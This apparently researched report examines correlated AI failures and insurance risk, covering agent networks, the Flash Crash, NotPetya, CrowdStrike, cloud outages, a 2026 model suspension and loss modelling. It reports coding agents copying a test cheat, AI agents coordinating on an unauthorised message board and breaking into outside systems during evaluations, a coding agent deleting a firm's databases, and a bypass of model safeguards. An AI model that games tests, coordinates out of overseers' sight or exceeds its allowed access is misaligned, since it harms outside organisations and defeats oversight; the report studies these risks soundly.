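The study gives companies that run teams of coding agents a good reason to test the agents together, since a model that behaves well alone may not do so in a team. It is much weaker evidence about failures that spread from one company to another, because all the agents in a network had the same task and could read each other's code, which competitors' agents rarely can. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task. Nobody knows how often a first cheat appears in real deployments, or whether a false stock figure would spread between ports and suppliers the way a cheat spreads between coding agents.

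Cheating also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Every network consisted of copies of one OpenAI model, so Vaid couldn't test whether adding a few agents that run a more resistant model would slow the spread. Such agents would lower s in the arithmetic used for the Windows outbreak. Because each agent has only six neighbours, that might be enough to slow the spread.

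### The Flash Crash

Trading programs all respond to market prices, even though they don't use each other's output. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official account by the two American regulators of securities and futures, begins with an investment company's automated order to sell $4.1 billion of contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

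High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and then passed them back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their own holdings. This raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster. The price of the contracts fell by more than 5% in under five minutes, and the fall spread to individual shares. The selling program followed its owner's instructions throughout. People still dispute how much of the crash it caused, partly because a London trader later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market that day.

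AI traders could form a similar loop if they drew the same conclusion from the same news, as the models in Ross and colleagues' simulated markets did from false commentary. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned that agents that respond alike "could amplify volatility in stress", according to Euronext. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank is testing for such herding. In a project with the Bank for International Settlements, it lets AI agents manage portfolios in simulated markets.

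Few financial companies have given agents that much freedom. In an October 2026 survey reported in Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 80% of respondents used agents to support human decisions, 46% had agents that could act within set limits, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee considers the use of agents in the most important financial functions still limited. It worries that agents could eventually move deposits and investments so fast that banks and regulators would have little time to respond, even if every agent worked as intended.

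Regulators' warnings about AI and simultaneous shocks are often not about AI systems failing. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) says that several weak points in the financial system could now fail at once, and one of its main reasons is the borrowing that pays for AI investment. If investors lost faith in AI companies' profits, lenders in many countries could suffer at the same time, even if every AI model worked perfectly. The report also says that recent market shocks had spread little and that the British system had held up.

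Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, was more worried about hacking. In August he wrote, as chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, that the effect of advanced AI on cyber risk was the most immediate threat to the global financial system, according to Insurance Business' *The Fed just doubled its AI risk warning* (2026). The article also reports that half the people in a Federal Reserve survey named AI as a risk to financial stability, up from 30% six months earlier. The survey had only about 20 respondents, so the rise amounts to roughly four people, and some respondents were thinking of share prices or data-centre debt.

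### Barriers and their price

A provider can keep a bad update from becoming a global event by releasing it in stages. Suppose it has 10,000 customers and sends the update to 1% of them on the first day, 10% on the second and everyone on the third. A fault that shows within hours reaches only 100 customers, but one that takes three days to show reaches all of them. A rare fault can also go unnoticed in the first group. If it harms one customer in 5,000 each day, there is only a 2% chance that it harms any of the first 100 that day.

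The provider must also be watching for the right thing. OpenAI tried its flattering model on a small number of users before the full release, who liked it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the numbers were favourable.

Restoring the old version works best where people can reverse what happened in the meantime. After the Flash Crash, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. A correction was only partly effective among Vaid's agents, whose copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat.

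Some experimental evidence also supports separating agents. When an agent that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, it cheated 70% of the time. A fresh agent that received only the first one's notes cheated 39% of the time, close to the 32% among agents that had started with an empty record. But agents can also use their links to warn each other. In the large networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test and 30% when they didn't. Warnings have to come early, since in a smaller experiment 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the system had already accepted the cheat, compared with 20% if it hadn't. A company that cuts its agents off from each other therefore needs another way to warn them all.

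Trading halts have a mixed record. During the Flash Crash, the Chicago exchange paused trading in the index contracts for five seconds, and their price began to recover. One case isn't enough to prove that the pause caused the recovery, and many individual shares kept falling on exchanges that hadn't paused trading. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and dropped it within days, after it had twice closed the market early. Investors who expected a halt may have rushed to sell before it came. Breeden has raised the possibility of halts for markets that faulty AI models disrupt, and these would face the same difficulty.

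These barriers slow down good changes along with bad ones, which does the most harm when the change is a security fix. Suppose 1,000 companies need a fix that has a one-in-1,000 chance of crashing every machine that installs it. If they all install it at once, it could stop all 1,000 together. If ten of them try it for five days first, and a bad fix always shows in that time, it can stop only those ten. But the other 990 stay exposed while they wait. If attackers break into 0.1% of unprotected companies a day, about five are hit in that time. At 2% a day, about 95 are, and a worm like Slammer could reach all 990 in one morning.

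The Slammer worm appeared six months after Microsoft published a fix for the flaw it used, and tens of thousands of machines still lacked the fix. Owners now have far less time to install fixes. Laux and colleagues say the gap between the discovery of a flaw and its first use in an attack is shrinking from months to hours, and UK Finance (2026), a banking trade body, reads the Bank of England's July report as a similar warning. A provider can safely test a new feature on a few customers for a week, but even a day may be too long to test a fix for a flaw that attackers already know.

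## Comparing with outages and attacks that have happened

A fault that reaches every customer within minutes may cost them very little, while a slower one may cost a few of them billions. This section compares how far five past failures reached with how much harm they did. Three didn't involve AI: the NotPetya malware of 2017, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024, and the Amazon and Microsoft cloud outages of October 2025. The other two happened in 2026, when a government order took two AI models away from their users, and several developers' models broke into outside systems during tests.

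| | NotPetya | CrowdStrike | Cloud outages | Model withdrawal | AI break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Russian malware in Ukrainian tax software | Faulty security update | Errors in the providers' own systems | US government order | Models under test got out of their test environments |
| Reach | Ukraine, then multinationals in many countries | 8.5 million Windows devices worldwide | Amazon: over 70,000 organisations | Every user of two models | A few outside organisations |
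| Duration | Months of losses | Days | Amazon: up to 12 hours. Microsoft: about 8 | 19 days | Unclear |
| Total loss | Over $10 billion | Over $5 billion in the US | Unclear | None measured | Unclear |
| Insured loss | About $3.3 billion | $0.5–1.1 billion | Amazon: $38–581 million | None reported | Unclear |
| What stayed unharmed | Computers with no link to an infected network | Macs, and Windows devices without CrowdStrike | Other clouds | All other models | Nearly everything else |
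| Recovery | Rebuilding from backups | Repairing devices one by one | Correcting the error | New safeguards, then the end of the order | Varied by victim |

### NotPetya

NotPetya began as an attack on Ukraine. According to the security company Aviatrix, hackers from Russian military intelligence tampered with the updates of M.E.Doc, a tax program that many Ukrainian companies used. The malware then spread through the internal networks of multinationals with operations or suppliers in Eastern Europe and hit dozens of firms worldwide, according to Reuters' *Merck's Cyber Attack Could Cost Insurers $275M*. Liberty Street Economics' *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021) calls this wider spread inadvertent.

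Companies had a warning a month earlier, when the WannaCry malware used the same Windows flaw to infect up to 10,000 computers an hour, at a cost of about $4 billion. Millions of computers still lacked the fix when NotPetya arrived, according to a case study from Columbia SIPA (2022). But the fix alone wouldn't have protected a company, because NotPetya also carried Mimikatz, a tool that collects passwords from a computer's memory. The malware could use passwords from a single unpatched machine to get into patched ones on the same network.

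The malware displayed a ransom demand, but victims could not recover their files by paying. The American drugmaker Merck had to stop production and borrow vaccines from the US government's emergency stockpile, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The Danish shipping company Maersk lost nearly every copy of the directory that controls access to its network. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that one copy survived because a power cut had taken Maersk's Ghana office offline before the malware reached it.

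Companies that NotPetya never infected lost money too. In *Pirates without Borders*, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) traced the damage from infected firms to their customers and found that this spread amplified the initial drop in profits fourfold, so a count of infected companies would miss most of the harm. Customers with few alternative suppliers lost the most, and bank credit helped firms cope.

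Four companies accounted for about 91% of the insured losses, although the event hit dozens of large firms. Property Claim Services (PCS), a unit of the data company Verisk that estimates insurers' losses from catastrophes, put the total just below $3.3 billion, according to the trade site Artemis. Merck accounted for about $2 billion and the three other companies for another $1 billion, according to Reinsurance News.

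About 90% of the loss also fell on policies that insurers hadn't written with cyberattacks in mind. Most were property policies, which Verisk says bore about 85% of the total during the first two years. An insurer that tracked accumulated risk only across its cyber policies would have seen about a tenth of the loss. Merck's insurers refused to pay a $1.4 billion claim, arguing that the attack was an act of war, which the policies excluded. A New Jersey judge rejected that argument in January 2022, four and a half years after the attack. An appeals court agreed with the judge, and the parties later settled, according to Security Affairs' *Merck settles with insurers regarding a $1.4 billion claim over NotPetya damages*.

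Early estimates of the damage were much too low. PCS first forecast that insurers would pay $275 million for Merck, about a seventh of its later figure. Companies had reported $1.2 billion in losses by the end of 2017, while the usual estimate of the worldwide total is now more than $10 billion. That estimate is rough, and Greenberg traced it to the White House. An insurer or relief agency that has to commit money in the first weeks of such an event should therefore expect its figures to grow, perhaps several times over.

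### Why insurers paid little for wide outages

The CrowdStrike update reached far more organisations than NotPetya. In July 2024 the company sent its customers' Windows computers a file with 21 input fields, but the software on those computers expected 20 and crashed. Cueto notes that about 8.5 million devices stopped working. CrowdStrike withdrew the file in less than 90 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand. Companies could hardly borrow technicians from their neighbours, who were repairing their own machines.

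The repair was tedious but simple. Once someone had deleted the faulty file, the computer usually restarted with its data intact. Losses in the United States still exceeded $5 billion, as estimated by the insurance firm Parametrix and cited in Actuarial Review. Parametrix put insured losses at between $540 million and $1.08 billion, roughly a tenth to a fifth of that total. Many companies had no cover for such an event, and many of those that did had policies that pay only after an interruption has lasted a set number of hours.

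Waiting periods matter even more for cloud outages, because most are over within a day. On 20 October 2025, two of Amazon's automated systems tried to update the same data at the same time. The fault was in the company's northern Virginia region, but it stopped services on other continents for up to 12 hours. Nine days later, Microsoft made a mistaken change to the settings of a network that delivers web pages and applications. A software bug disabled the checks meant to catch such mistakes. Microsoft restored an earlier configuration, and the outage lasted about eight hours.

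CyberCube estimated that the Amazon outage affected more than 70,000 organisations and would cost insurers between $38 million and $581 million, or about $540 to $8,300 per organisation. Even at $581 million each, it would take about 70 such outages to match what insurers paid for the California wildfires of January 2025.

Policies that cover losses from a supplier's failure often have waiting periods of eight hours or more, according to Actuarial Review. Suppose an online shop loses $10,000 an hour when its cloud provider is down, and its policy pays only for the hours after the first eight. A 12-hour outage costs the shop $120,000, of which the insurer pays $40,000. If the outage lasts eight hours, the shop loses $80,000 and the insurer pays nothing. Many policies also have a sublimit, a lower cap on this kind of loss, which reduces the largest payments.

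The insurer's small bill therefore depends on the contract's terms as much as on the harm. Because the insurer doesn't pay for the first eight hours, its bill would rise faster than the length of the outage. A 48-hour outage is four times as long as a 12-hour one, but the insurer would pay for 40 hours instead of four, or ten times as much, unless the sublimit capped the payment. An insurer can therefore learn little from half-day outages about what it would owe after a two-day one.

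Insurers call events like these "kitty cats", meaning small catastrophes. Actuarial Review warns that several in one year could add up, and two occurred within ten days in October 2025. A shop with no insurance, or one whose outages all end within the policy's waiting period, bears the whole loss each time.

### Nineteen days without two models

The withdrawal of Anthropic's two newest models in June 2026 is the clearest case so far of AI customers everywhere losing the same service at once. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, it was the first time a government had forced a developer to suspend general access to a model. The two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were released on 9 June and shared one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work.

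Anthropic received a US government order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government was reacting to a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Access ended at 9:59 that evening, according to a log kept by the programmer Willison (2026).

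The order didn't cover American users, but they lost access too. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it had to suspend the models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. National borders could have limited the suspension only if Anthropic had been able to make that check.

It is hard to establish how many people this affected. Anthropic wrote of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that figure covers everyone who could have used the model, not just those who had started to in three days. Mythos 5 had far fewer users, but they had more specific plans for it. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations that month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), and more than a hundred technology and security executives signed a letter asking the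 government to reverse its order. They complained that the order had taken the best models away from people who find and fix flaws. The British MP Alistair Carns wrote that hospitals in his country had been piloting the model (Willing, *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*, 2026).

Most users of Fable 5 could easily switch to Anthropic's other models, which kept working. The error message that Willison recorded suggested one of them, Opus 4.8. GitHub (2026), which offers Claude through its coding assistant Copilot, suspended Fable 5 in all its products but kept the older Claude models available.

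Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, studied the pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) that 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 in those first three days made to public GitHub projects. While Fable 5 was available, 82.3% of the requests written with Claude named it. During the suspension, 0.9% named Fable 5 and 74.6% named Opus 4.8. Hua then compared how many of the changes the projects accepted within a week. To adjust for anything else that changed in those weeks, Hua used a comparison group of 8,908 programmers who had never used Fable 5.

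The acceptance rate was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher, so there may have been no effect. The programmers didn't slow down during the suspension either. They opened an average of 5.0 requests a day during it, compared with 4.8 before the release and 5.2 after the suspension.

Acceptance is a crude measure of useful work, because in a sample of the requests, the programmers had accepted 95% of their own changes. Their acceptance rate was also about 93% before Fable 5 came out, which left little room for improvement. Private company projects may have been different. But the result makes sense, because these programmers moved from the best available model to the second best and never had to work without one.

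Some customers may have gone to other developers. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an unsigned blog post, examined traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Anthropic's share of the text sent through the service fell from 20.7% in the week of the order to 17.6% two weeks later, while the Chinese developer Z.ai's share rose from zero to 6.7%. But Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model four days after the order, at a tenth of Fable 5's price, so it would probably have gained customers anyway. Anthropic's share had also been only 19.1% in the week before Fable 5 came out. And people who use OpenRouter have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they are a poor guide to how a hospital would behave if its vendor had to test every new model.

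No source gives a measured financial loss. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) mentions no cost for the June suspension, though it reports that Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing warned investors the government could do the same again. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) left its forecast of the company's revenue unchanged at $93 billion a year by May 2027. The security teams that lost access to Mythos 5 may have found some flaws later, but the delay would show up in financial accounts only if an attacker found those flaws first.

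Everyone lost the models on the same evening, but access returned in stages. Some American organisations regained Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June. The public regained Fable 5 on 1 July, and customers who reached it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. Fable 5 also returned with a stricter filter, which passed some ordinary coding requests to Opus 4.8. That filter blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and helped to end the suspension, so *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) slightly overstates the case when it describes the order as a withdrawal "that the provider cannot fix". But Anthropic also needed a government to reverse its decision, whereas an engineer at Amazon could end a cloud outage by correcting a fault.

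A much smaller incident during the suspension showed that customers who can switch models may still depend on a single platform to reach them. According to GitHub's *Incident with Copilot Availability* (2026), a configuration error on 17 June removed most of the advanced models from Copilot in every region for about 70 minutes. A programmer who had switched from Fable 5 to another model in Copilot the week before could have lost that one too. The error came at a quiet time of day, some models stayed available, and GitHub fixed it by undoing the change.

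### Break-ins at four developers

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems. These were failures of AI behaviour, unlike the June withdrawal, in which the models themselves kept working as before.

The largest incident involved the OpenAI agents that got into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent AI evaluation group, investigated it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 joined the attack. Most seemed to be looking for information on how OpenAI scored the evaluation. An insurer should count this as one failure rather than 700, because the agents ran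 in one evaluation and influenced each other.

Anthropic described four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The instructions in its tests told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic put part of the blame on the models, which it judged had behaved recklessly by discounting evidence that the systems around them were real. It found no attempt to hide what they had done. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

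Similar incidents at four developers in three months could be a coincidence. Suppose eight developers run such tests, and each independently has a 10% chance of an incident in any three months. The chance that at least four have one in the same period is then about one in 200. If each has a 50% chance, it rises to 64%. Coincidence is therefore plausible only if such incidents are already common, which would itself be worrying. The disclosures also weren't fully independent. After OpenAI's became public, other developers had good reason to search their own records and may have found incidents they would otherwise have missed, so the announcements may be closer together in time than the break-ins were.

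A shared testing practice better explains why incidents at different companies are similar. Developers test whether their models can attack computer systems by asking them to do it, and they rely on a barrier between the test and the outside world. When that barrier has a gap, a capable model that is already trying to break into systems can end up attacking real ones. This would produce similar incidents even at companies that share no model, cloud or software, provided they all test in the same way and their models become good enough at around the same time.

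But a gap in the barrier wasn't enough to cause harm by itself. A model that stopped when it encountered signs of a real company's network would have done no harm, but Anthropic's models carried on. If developers train their models in similar ways to finish difficult tasks, the models may share a tendency to continue despite such signs. That would be an example of the second route in Zurich and St. Gallen's research, a weakness common to systems from different makers. The published accounts aren't detailed enough to establish this. The OpenAI agents were looking for information about their scores, while Anthropic's models were pursuing their assigned task in what the instructions called a simulation, so different faults could have produced similar results.

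The distinction affects what fewer incidents would mean. If developers seal their tests better, break-ins during tests should become rarer even if the models' habits stay the same. But customers' agents often need internet access to do their jobs. Testing whether the shared habit exists would require giving different developers' models the same well-sealed test, including clear signs that a target is real, and counting how many stop.

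The known victims of these break-ins were individual organisations, and nothing suggests that the models' access spread from one victim to thousands of others. The break-ins are better evidence about how such an event could begin than about how far it would spread. NotPetya also entered through one company's software, but it did most of its damage on the networks it reached afterwards.

### Damage that a restart can't undo

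Across these cases, wider reach didn't mean greater losses. The June withdrawal took a product away from a potential audience of hundreds of millions and caused no measured loss. Amazon's outage affected more than 70,000 organisations and cost insurers at most $581 million by CyberCube's estimate. NotPetya caused Merck alone an insured loss more than three times as large. Losses from the outages were low because the victims' data survived and somebody could restore the service. Five well-known events are too few to establish a rule, and a failure could be both wide and severe.

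The total loss from a failure depends on how long the outage lasts and how much damage remains after service is restored. If n organisations each lose r dollars an hour for t hours, plus d dollars of damage that restoring the service doesn't undo, the total loss is n(rt + d). Suppose a failure hits 70,000 organisations that each lose $1,000 an hour for 12 hours. If d is zero, the total loss is $840 million, and cutting the outage to six hours would halve it. If each organisation also suffers $100,000 of permanent damage, such as payments to the wrong people or records it can't recover, the total loss is $7.84 billion, and cutting the outage to six hours would save only about 5%.

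Fast recovery can still reduce permanent damage if the harm builds up gradually, but someone has to notice the harm first, which usually takes longer with wrong answers than with an outage. Other harm happens too fast to interrupt. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's databases took nine seconds, so cutting it off after a minute would not have saved them.

The outages therefore provide useful evidence about n, r and t. They show that one mistake can stop tens of thousands of organisations on several continents, and that providers can usually undo it within a day. They provide almost no evidence about d, which was close to zero for most victims, so an insurer could not reliably estimate the cost of a harmful model by multiplying the cost of past outages.

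NotPetya is a better guide to permanent damage, but it is one event, and its cost depended heavily on whose networks the malware happened to enter. The insured loss was about $3.3 billion. It would have been about $1.3 billion without Merck, or more than $7 billion with two more victims like Merck, even if the malware, the flaw it exploited and the speed of spread had been the same.

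## Estimating the loss in a bad year

An insurer has to estimate how much it could lose in a bad year, even one unlike any it has had. A single past event is a poor basis for its reserves, because the loss can depend heavily on who is hit. If the NotPetya cyberattack had missed Merck, insurers would have paid less than half as much. Insurers usually use the 1-in-200-year loss, which is the amount that a year's losses have a 0.5% chance of exceeding. European Union rules require them to hold enough money to survive a year that bad.

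Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms for failures of their AI systems. Each firm has a 1% chance of a failure in any year, and a failure costs $1 million. The average is 100 failures a year, or $100 million in losses, however the failures are related. But the 1-in-200-year loss can range from $127 million to $10 billion, depending on which firms fail together.

### One average, four bad years

If the failures are independent, the number per year has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or 9.95. On a bell curve, 0.5% of outcomes lie more than 2.58 standard deviations above the average, which here means more than 100 + 2.58 × 9.95, or about 126 failures. The true distribution is slightly skewed towards high counts, and an exact calculation gives 127. The 1-in-200-year loss is therefore $127 million, only $27 million more than the average.

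Now suppose the firms are spread over ten regions, with 1,000 in each, and each region independently has a 1% chance per year of a disaster that hits every firm in it. One such disaster costs $1 billion. The chance of a year without any is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, and the chance of exactly one is 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹, or 9.1%. That leaves a 0.43% chance of two or more. Because 0.43% is less than 0.5%, the 1-in-200-year loss is $1 billion.

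In the global case, a single event has a 1% chance of happening each year and hits all 10,000 firms. The insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. Since 1% is more than 0.5%, or 1 in 200, the 1-in-200-year loss is the full $10 billion.

The mixed case combines a worldwide trigger with independent failures. The trigger has a 1% chance of occurring each year and hits 30% of the firms, wherever they are. Each firm also has a 0.702% yearly chance of failing independently. This brings its total risk to 1%, because its chance of avoiding both kinds of failure is 0.997 × 0.99298, or 0.99. In a year without the trigger, about 70 firms fail. In a year with it, 3,000 fail at once and about 49 of the other 7,000 fail independently, for a loss of $3.05 billion. The average is still 0.99 × 70.2 + 0.01 × 3,049, or 100 failures a year.

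| How failures are related | Typical year | 1-in-200-year loss | Multiple of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | About $100 million | $127 million | 1.3 |
| Ten independent regions | Nothing | $1 billion | 10 |
| Worldwide trigger that hits 30% | About $70 million | $3.05 billion | 30 |
| One event that hits everyone | Nothing | $10 billion | 100 |

In the mixed case, seven in ten firms escape damage even in the year of the trigger, but the insurer would still need three times as much money as it would for ten separate regional disasters. Pooling risk across firms can fail when their losses have a single cause, even if only some firms are hit.

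The 30% share of firms hit is an assumption, but a plausible one. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and co-authors, attributes over 80% of deployments to three model providers, which would be about 27% each if they had equal shares. A fault at one provider needn't harm all its customers, though. The paper notes that each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and that most application developers keep a backup with another provider. If these factors halved the share of firms hit to 15%, the 1-in-200-year loss would fall to about $1.6 billion.

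The 1-in-200-year loss is also sensitive to the trigger's probability. Suppose the trigger still hits 30% of firms but has a yearly chance of 0.4% instead of 1%, and independent failures increase to keep the average yearly loss the same. The 1-in-200-year loss then drops from $3.05 billion to about $118 million, because the trigger's yearly chance is now below the 0.5% cutoff. An insurer could comfortably meet the 1-in-200 standard and still go bankrupt when the trigger occurred. The average loss across the worst 0.5% of years is a better measure of this risk, since it would still be about $2.5 billion.

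### Small correlations in a large pool

An insurer can get into trouble with much less than a 30% trigger. In *The Unholy Trinity*, Kousky and Cooke (2009) worked through nearly the same example for homeowners' insurance, with 10,000 policies that each have a 1% yearly chance of a loss. They calculated how high premiums must be to cover the claims, without other funds, in 99.5% of years. If losses are independent, premiums must be 1.26 times the expected loss. If every pair of policies has a correlation of just 0.001, they must be 1.85 times the expected loss, and at 0.01 they must be 3.58 times.

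The variance formula from the earlier sections explains the jump. Correlation multiplies the standard deviation by √(1 + 9,999ρ), which is 3.3 when ρ is 0.001 and 10 when ρ is 0.01. The 10,000 policies form nearly 50 million pairs, so even a tiny correlation within each pair adds a lot to the total variance.

Kousky and Cooke then asked who would buy insurance at such prices. They assumed that an extra dollar matters less to people the more money they have, and that a loss destroys the whole house. At a price of 1.85 times the expected loss, insurance makes sense only for people with between 75.5% and 98.2% of their wealth in the house. At 3.58 times, it doesn't make sense for anyone. People who decline disaster insurance may therefore be behaving sensibly.

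Real insurers also hold investors' money, so premiums alone needn't cover the worst year. Suppose investors want a 10% yearly return for putting up the difference between the premiums and the 1-in-200-year loss. Ignoring other costs, the insurer must then collect about $102 million a year from the 10,000 firms if their failures are independent, $182 million in the ten-region case, $368 million in the mixed case and $1 billion in the global case, although the firms' losses average $100 million a year in every case.

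Kousky and Cooke's prices may even be too low for AI, because they assume that total losses follow a bell curve. If a worldwide trigger with a 1% yearly chance hit 10% of the firms, the correlation between any two firms would be only about 0.01. A bell curve would give a 1-in-200-year loss of $358 million, but the actual figure is about $1.08 billion, because 1,000 firms fail together and about 81 others fail independently. The average correlation isn't enough to estimate this loss, either. It is about 0.10 in the regional case and 0.09 in the mixed case, yet the mixed case has three times the 1-in-200-year loss.

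Small correlations also undermine reinsurance, which relies on combining pools that seem unrelated. Suppose two insurers each cover N = 5,000 of the firms, and the losses of any two firms have a correlation of ρ = 0.001. The correlation between the insurers' total losses is Nρ/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), which is 5/5.999, or about 0.83. A reinsurer that covered both would have something close to one large risk.

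The correlation between American flood claims also grows as counties are grouped together. Kousky and Cooke found an average correlation of 0.04 between pairs of randomly chosen counties. Between two groups of 100 counties it was 0.23, and between two groups of 500 it was 0.71. The formula with ρ at 0.04 predicts higher values, but it assumes that all counties have similar losses, and a few counties have far larger flood losses than the rest.

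Those few enormous losses are dangerous even without correlation. Suppose the 10,000 firms fail independently and a failure still costs $1 million on average, but the chance that it costs more than x dollars falls in proportion to x⁻¹·⁵. About once in 200 years, a single firm would lose more than $246 million, and the 1-in-200-year total would exceed $300 million instead of $127 million. With an exponent of two or less, as the flood claims seem to have, the variance is infinite, so past averages are an unstable guide and adding more regions doesn't limit the extreme losses. Merck's share of the NotPetya losses suggests that software damage can be just as unevenly distributed.

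### Why calm years mislead

In the mixed case, failures are completely independent in every year without the trigger, and there is an 82% chance that 20 years pass without the trigger occurring. An insurer with data from only those years would measure a correlation of zero and estimate an average loss of $70 million and a 1-in-200-year loss of about $93 million. The real 1-in-200-year loss is 33 times as high. More customers or more careful record-keeping wouldn't improve the estimate, because the records contain no sign of the trigger.

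Kousky and Cooke show how this happens with Florida's storms. Wind damage and flood damage often have little to do with each other, since a river can flood without wind and a windy storm can bring little rain. But a severe hurricane causes both. When Kousky and Cooke ranked the monthly wind and flood claims of Florida counties from 2002 to 2006, the highest wind claims tended to coincide with the highest flood claims.

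Statisticians say two losses have tail dependence when the chance that one is extreme, given that the other is, does not shrink toward zero as the definition of "extreme" gets stricter. Losses that jointly follow the standard bell-curve model have no tail dependence unless they are perfectly correlated. An insurer that uses this model therefore assumes that the worst losses mostly occur separately, even if it has measured the ordinary correlation accurately.

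Hurricane Katrina led to claims under kinds of insurance that had seemed unrelated, covering cargo, floating casinos, cars, workers' injuries and lives. Repairs also cost more than usual because so many people needed them at once. A worldwide AI failure could raise costs in the same way if thousands of firms competed for the same few specialists. In the mixed case, a rise in the cost per firm from $1 million to $1.5 million would increase the loss from $3.05 billion to nearly $4.6 billion.

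AI systems that share a flaw normally fail on different days because firms give them different tasks. Records of those separate failures can't show how many systems would fail at once if they all encountered the same trigger.

Even with 27 years of flood data, 91% of the correlations between pairs of counties were too small to distinguish from zero. Generative AI has been in widespread use for about four years, and with four yearly observations, a correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to pass the same test.

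### Correlation inside a firm and between firms

Researchers on cyber insurance faced this difficulty long before large language models existed. Many blamed the market's slow growth on worms and viruses, which can disable thousands of companies at once. In *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*, Böhme and Kataria (2006) replied that cyber risks differ in how they are correlated, and that two kinds of correlation matter, one between computers inside a firm and the other between the firms an insurer covers.

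A dishonest employee might damage many of one firm's computers without affecting any other firm. That firm has a strong reason to buy insurance, because its losses come all at once, and the insurer can pool the risk easily. A worm can disable many computers in many firms. Those firms want insurance just as much, but the insurer has to charge much more because the risk is harder to pool.

AI failures can also be isolated or affect many firms at once. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's databases did heavy damage inside one company, but it did not make a similar loss elsewhere more likely that day. A bad update to a foundation model could disrupt several departments of one firm and thousands of other firms at the same time. An insurer could reasonably offer generous cover for the first kind of failure and very little for the second, even if both cost the customer the same.

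A later survey, *Modeling and pricing cyber insurance* (2023), separates systematic risks, in which firms share a weakness, from systemic ones, in which damage spreads from one firm to another. The mixed case includes only systematic risk. If each failed firm also brought down some of its customers, a trigger that initially hit far fewer than 30% of firms could cause the same loss.

### How insurers model storms

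The worked example uses assumed probabilities. For storms, insurers get probabilities from catastrophe models, and Verisk's *Modeling Natural and Man-Made Catastrophe* explains the method. Modellers first simulate tens of thousands of events, based on where storms are likely to occur, how strong they are likely to be and how often they come. For each event, the model calculates the intensity at every location, such as the wind speed or the height of the sea surge. It then looks up the exposure, meaning the insured buildings in the area, with their values, uses and construction.

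The next step uses a damage function, an equation that converts intensity into damage. Engineers develop these equations from laboratory tests, surveys of damaged buildings and insurance claims. Suppose a simulated storm brings winds of 180 kilometres an hour to a $300,000 house. If the damage function for that type of house gives damage of 10% of the house's value at that speed, the repair costs $30,000. If the owner has to pay the first $5,000 under the policy, the insurer pays the other $25,000.

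The model repeats this for every house and every storm. After simulating 10,000 years, the insurer can rank the yearly totals, and the fiftieth largest is roughly the 1-in-200-year loss. Modellers also compare the results with past disasters to check that the model doesn't consistently overestimate or underestimate damage.

Verisk, which sells catastrophe models, credits them with keeping insurers solvent. Hurricane Andrew caused more than $16 billion of insured damage in 1992 and left at least 11 insurers insolvent, while natural catastrophes in 2011 caused $110 billion of insured losses and bankrupted none. But the 2011 losses included separate disasters in Japan, New Zealand, Thailand and the United States, and reinsurers can pool such losses well, so modelling may explain only part of the difference.

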